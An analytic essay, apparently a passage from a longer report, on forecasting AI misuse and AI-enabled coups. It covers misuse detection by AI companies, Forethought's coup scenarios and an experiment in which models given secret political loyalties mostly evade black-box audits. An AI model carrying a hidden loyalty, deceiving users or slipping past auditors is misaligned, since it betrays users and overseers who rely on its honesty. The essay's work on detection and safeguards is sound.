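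Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. That would help those organizations protect themselves, but it left everyone else relying on Anthropic's word.

The September 2026 report partly answers the objection. It lists web domains, network addresses and app names for many of the cases, along with archived copies of published propaganda. Microsoft had independently described a theft method used by one of the groups, a Russian espionage operation. Outsiders can use such material to confirm that an operation existed, but not what it did with Claude. Some readers remained unconvinced, including an X user quoted in The National (2026) who complained about yet more claims that nobody could verify.

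That complaint is fairest for the biological cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and many scientific details, because publishing them could endanger the researchers or spread dangerous knowledge. These are sensible reasons, but the omissions make the report's most alarming claims the hardest to check. An independent auditor could check those claims against the records without making the records public.

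### Notice before the misuse began

A company that monitors its model can detect misuse only after somebody sends a request, so the misuse is already under way or has at least been attempted. The company can still warn of what the user plans to do next, and the most promising cases involve people who asked for help with plans.

In one case, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The request revealed the kind of actor, the act and the target, though OpenAI's June 2026 summary gives no date for the campaign. In another, from May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to use a military institute to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Papers that Anthropic saw later suggested that the research had already gone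 beyond a proposal, so the request may not have given advance warning of the experiment. The operator of the service the scientists were using was banned but returned within days.

Monitors have more time to detect weapons development. Anthropic argues that a model's developer can notice such work at the design stage, whereas governments and UN panels have usually had to reconstruct it from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and found no evidence that the group had a working weapon. By then, however, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

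A plan can also be weak evidence of intent to carry it out. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defenses changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Armies routinely prepare for wars that never happen, so this barely changes the probability of an attack and doesn't indicate when one might happen.

Monitors have the least time to stop hackers. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one company, and took about three hours to gain full control of another victim's cloud systems. Anthropic would have to recognize the hackers within hours to prevent thefts like these, and if it took three weeks, it could protect only later victims.

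## Scenario studies of power grabs aided by AI

No AI-enabled coup has ever happened, so forecasters have no record of successes, failures and false alarms and must rely on arguments and imagined scenarios. The most detailed are in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which describes how a few people, or even one, could take over a country using AI in place of human supporters. It concerns systems far more capable than those of April 2025, which would surpass top human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking.

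### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster without past cases has to borrow a base rate from a reference class, a set of events that seem similar. The best data is on military coups, but these hardly ever happen in mature democracies. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says democracies look less secure against a head of state who gradually removes the checks on his own power. His clearest example is Venezuela, and Hungary is a more recent one. Powell and Thyne's list of coups excludes such self-coups.

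Companies seize power even more rarely. Davidson mentions an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country, but he knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its weapons to seize power. Filan suggests, as a possible example, the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, who marched towards Moscow and then gave up.

| Reference class | Record | Implied chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
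| Coup attempts, average country in the 2010s | 1.2% of country-years | 30% |
| Successful coups, average country in the 2010s | 0.7% of country-years | 18% |
| The United States since 1789 | No successful coup in 237 years | 11%, by Laplace's rule |
| Elected leaders who dismantle a democracy | A few well-known cases | About 2% for the US, Davidson's guess |
| Companies that overthrow a rich democracy | No case that Davidson mentions | No usable rate |

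These figures range from 2 to 30 percent and don't account for AI. The United States is very different from the average country, so the first two are probably much too high for it. Laplace's rule is a standard formula for estimating the chance of events that have never happened, but most of its 11 percent comes from its starting assumption that every possible rate is equally likely. A still wider reference class would suggest a higher figure. An interview with Davidson by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, includes the remark that democracy is the exception in human history.

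Mature democracies have few military coups because their soldiers refuse to take part. If AI can replace the soldiers, the low past rate of coups no longer applies.

### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. Davidson and his colleagues first consider the most open way to end this dependence, AI that obeys one leader. For example, an army might buy robots in a hurry during a crisis, and the president, as commander in chief, might insist that they follow his orders. If the developer trains them to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, they may carry out an illegal order. Davidson is not sure that American law would forbid such an army, because the Constitution's drafters did not have robots in mind.

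A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice. A model with one appears to serve its users while secretly advancing somebody else's interests. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and that generation could make its successors loyal to him too. Some of those models might eventually design or run military equipment. An army could test them carefully before buying them and still miss a loyalty introduced years earlier.

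Exclusive access to powerful AI is the remaining risk factor. Forethought expects rising costs, faster progress and government centralization to reduce the number of leading AI projects. With automation, fewer people in each project would also need to use its best models. The few who still had access could use them to break into military systems, plan a political campaign or design weapons. They could also give AI systems hidden loyalties that outside auditors, with weaker AI, could not find.

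A coup might not need much of the army. In a conventional coup, plotters try to convince every officer that the others have already joined, which is why they seize radio stations. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

He expects a sharp change when AI can fully replace people. As he explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a leader whose staff merely use AI still depends on the staff. Weaker systems could help a government watch its opponents or make a military coup easier, but they would not remove the need for human support.

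### Which coup indicators would survive

Analysts usually learn of a plot because officers complain, a plotter tries to recruit a colleague who reports it, or a unit moves unexpectedly. Automation would weaken all these indicators, some more than others.

Officers' grievances are of little use in predicting what a president will do once he no longer needs the officers, but their objections to him could still be informative. In the scenarios, generals who resist lose their jobs and officials resign over the use of AI in government. An analyst who followed such disputes might notice a struggle for control of the AI systems well before anyone used them in a coup.

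A president would need to recruit almost no one if he could have the robots he buys built to obey him. A company executive would still need accomplices, at least until AI had replaced the employees who might notice what he was doing. Troop movements would come too late to give forecasters much warning, because robots already stationed in the capital would have almost no distance to travel.

A private army built in secret would leave more traces. Davidson and his colleagues argue that automated factories could produce one without human workers, but the factories would still need land, materials and electricity. However, a plant making delivery drones may look much like one making armed drones, and its owner might be able to convert it quickly.

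Removing the need for human consent matters most, because bargaining with many people takes time and gives each of them a chance to refuse or reveal the plan. Strikes and mass protests also work because leaders need people's cooperation, so a leader with enough robots would have much less to fear from them.

Davidson points out that a president could carry out a power grab in plain sight and claim a legitimate reason for each step. Everyone would know who was acting and see most of what he did, but they wouldn't know whether he intended to stay in power illegally. He might not know either. Forethought suspects that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose. In Nye's terms, the president's decision would be a mystery, whereas a hidden loyalty in a company's model is a secret, which auditors could in principle find years before anyone used it.

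### Ten plotters or five hundred

Grimes's leak model gives a rough estimate of how much a smaller conspiracy reduces the risk of exposure. The table shows the chance that at least one person exposes a plot within two years. The first two rows use the lowest and highest leak rates that Grimes estimated, and the third uses an invented rate for people who might lose their nerve or sell the secret to the government.

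| Chance that each person leaks in a year | 10 plotters | 500 plotters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 2.45 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | Over 99.9% |

At the leak rates Grimes estimated, even the large plot would probably stay secret for two years. The number of plotters determines whether the secret holds only if each plotter is much more likely to talk than that, which is plausible for a coup.

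Someone outside the plot could still catch ten plotters. Forethought recommends that AI companies log how people use their models and that the models alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. If such measures had a 20 percent chance of exposing the plot each year, the ten plotters' risk of exposure over two years, using Grimes's highest leak rate, would rise from 0.5 to 36 percent. Reliable logs might be more likely than informants to expose a small plot, provided the plotters could not switch them off.

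A hidden loyalty may also have to go undetected for much longer than two years. Davidson imagines someone running a newly invented test on a stored copy of a model five years after its training and discovering what the company had done.

### Proposed signs and their innocent explanations

When asked how people could tell that the risk was growing, Davidson suggested watching the gap between the leading companies' models and everyone else's, the wealth of AI companies, and how far governments and armies have automated. He would also watch whether courts and legislatures can see how officials and companies use dangerous capabilities. He included the usual measures of democratic health as well, such as fair elections, press freedom, censorship and surveillance.

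The table combines several of his signs with others that follow from Forethought's scenarios and proposed safeguards. Nobody has counted how often these signs occur for innocent reasons, so the last column is only a rough judgment.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How much it suggests a power grab |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps models much stronger than its public ones | Testing, safety and commercial secrecy | Almost nothing, since every leading company does this to some degree |
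| Only a few people can use the strongest model | Protection against theft and misuse | Little |
| A large share of internal computing has no stated purpose | An unannounced product or confidential research | Little at first, more if the company refuses to explain it to auditors |
| A government replaces officials with AI | Saving money or improving services | Little, unless the AI has unusually weak legal limits |
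| Leaders remove logs, inspectors or rules requiring several people's approval | Reorganization, cost or an emergency | A moderate amount |
| Military AI must put one leader's orders above the law | Careless drafting or wartime haste | A good deal about the danger, less about anyone's plans |
| A model no longer matches the digital fingerprint taken after training | An update that nobody recorded | A good deal, if nobody can account for the change |

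Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that a power grab is under way in a given year, and that leaders remove important oversight in 60 percent of years with a power grab and 10 percent of years without one. Seeing leaders remove important oversight would then raise the probability of a power grab from 0.2 percent to only 1.2 percent. That could justify asking them to restore the oversight, but it would hardly justify accusing them of treason.

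Combining the signs helps less than forecasters might hope, because a war could produce most of them at once. Governments at war would rush to deploy military AI, restrict access and skip the usual reviews. Forethought worries about crises because they give a leader both an opportunity to seize power and a respectable excuse.

Several signs also resemble ordinary work. A researcher who builds a disloyal model may be testing whether auditors can find it, and someone who searches for security flaws may intend to fix them. Forethought notes that some misuse might become clear only over many sessions, so it recommends comparing the logs with each user's official duties.

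The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies intelligence warning methods to a related danger, humans losing control of AI systems. It separates possible indicators, which are theoretical, from documented evidence that a behavior has occurred. By that standard, most proposed signs of an AI-enabled coup are still possible indicators. Officials can use them to see where a coup would be easier, so the signs are better suited to estimating risk than to issuing a specific warning.

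### Testing models for hidden loyalties

Hidden loyalties are the only part of the argument that researchers can already test, by deliberately building them into models and asking auditors to find them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, secretly favor one politician. In certain conversations, the models encouraged users to take extreme actions that would benefit that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations not meant to trigger it.

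The audits were "black-box", meaning auditors could study the models' responses but not their internal workings. The auditors tried five techniques with different amounts of advance knowledge, collecting 30 responses for each combination. Auditors who did not know whom the model favored detected the loyalty in none of 1,350 responses from the three main models, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17 percent and averaged about 5 percent.

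When auditors asked directly about the right politician, they detected loyalty at least 3 times in 30 in each of the three models. They found none in the original models using the same techniques, so even a few such responses would justify a closer look. An auditor who suspected loyalty to a particular executive or president would therefore have some chance of confirming it. But detection never exceeded about 3 percent for models trained on a smaller share of loyal examples.

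An automated auditor did better when it knew both the politician and the trigger, drawing out the behavior in 40 to 50 percent of its attempts. However, the smallest original model, which had no hidden loyalty, produced similar behavior in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 40 percent for the version with the loyalty. For that model, an apparent detection was therefore much more likely when there was no loyalty to find.

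Lamerton and Roger suggest repeating audits with different beneficiaries' names and different triggers, then comparing the results, but they consider a broad search too expensive. Checking 100 possible beneficiaries and 50 triggers, with 20 attempts for each pair, would take 100,000 audits. That many might be justified for a model that will control weapons, although the right trigger might not be among the 50.

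Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of several training sets for suspicious content. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 promoted the loyalty when 12.5 percent of the data did, and 1 of 3 when the share was about 3 percent. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade this check. An executive who controlled the company might also refuse to hand over the data, so Forethought wants independent auditors to have access to it, the training code and the model's internal workings.

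### Published probabilities

Forethought's report calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability. In the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, published on 17 July 2025, Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, compared with about 2 percent if existing political trends continued without AI. Asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but did not give a number.

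He repeated the 10 percent to AXRP, without giving a time period, and called it "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more power. He was less sure that anyone would decide to do something egregious, or that the plan would work. A 40 percent chance for each of two such steps gives a 16 percent chance of both. He then wondered whether he should add the chances of a company coup and a government coup. If each had a 16 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 29 percent, so his reasoning is compatible with almost three times his estimate.

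Davidson also expects the danger to emerge and be settled within a period of about four years, possibly between elections. If the extra 8 percentage points of risk all fell in that period, the extra risk would be about 2 points a year. But he doesn't say when the period will begin.

Alexander gives a larger number in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, but for a much broader question. If AI does not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30 percent chance that something else will permanently limit what humanity can achieve. That figure covers oppressive regimes, partly misaligned AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war, so it does not yield a coup forecast. Independent estimates may be scarce because the field is small. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours says it knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk.

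### Objections and replies

Alexander doubts that a company coup would stay secret. He thinks it would have to involve the chief executive, members of the team that shapes the model's values, and security staff who should notice unauthorized changes. He compares it to a hospital director persuading doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. He finds a government coup more frightening, though he expects Americans to have many chances to learn about it and stop it.

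Davidson partly agrees. He told Filan that a company that asked its whole staff to keep a coup secret would fail. He also doubts that one model could easily control an army's hundreds of different AI systems, especially if contractors and security officers reviewed the designs. But he replies that a company may eventually replace the employees who could object. Alexander's objection is therefore strong as long as people do the work, so the number of employees who can still inspect a model's training is worth watching.

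Filan asked why everyone else would not use AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that the plotters might have much better AI, or that the government might control the machines it runs on. A citizen with an excellent model, for example, cannot install it on the army's robots. But defenders could do well if several companies stayed close to the frontier. Their models could audit one another for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI control a robot and give another's the power to shut it down.

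A plotter might also fear his own AI. Filan argued that an executive who could give a model a hidden loyalty should worry that it was hiding other goals from him too. Davidson replied that the company might have better tests than outsiders and good reason to trust them. But he conceded that an executive who took the danger seriously would hesitate to deploy the model throughout the army, as the coup would require.

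Forecasts of AI-enabled coups are almost impossible to score meaningfully. Suppose one forecaster gives the United States a 10 percent chance of such a coup over 30 years and another gives it 2 percent. If no coup occurs in that time, the second forecaster gets a better Brier score (0.0004 against 0.01), but this is weak evidence of better judgment because both forecasters thought that outcome likely, at 90 and 98 percent.

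Davidson and his colleagues call their scenarios illustrative, and most of their recommendations do not depend on predicting who will act or when. They want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons and give humans a reliable way to switch them off. Forecasters could still make verifiable shorter-term predictions, such as whether an army will adopt these rules by a given date or whether auditors will find a loyalty that researchers have planted in an AI system.
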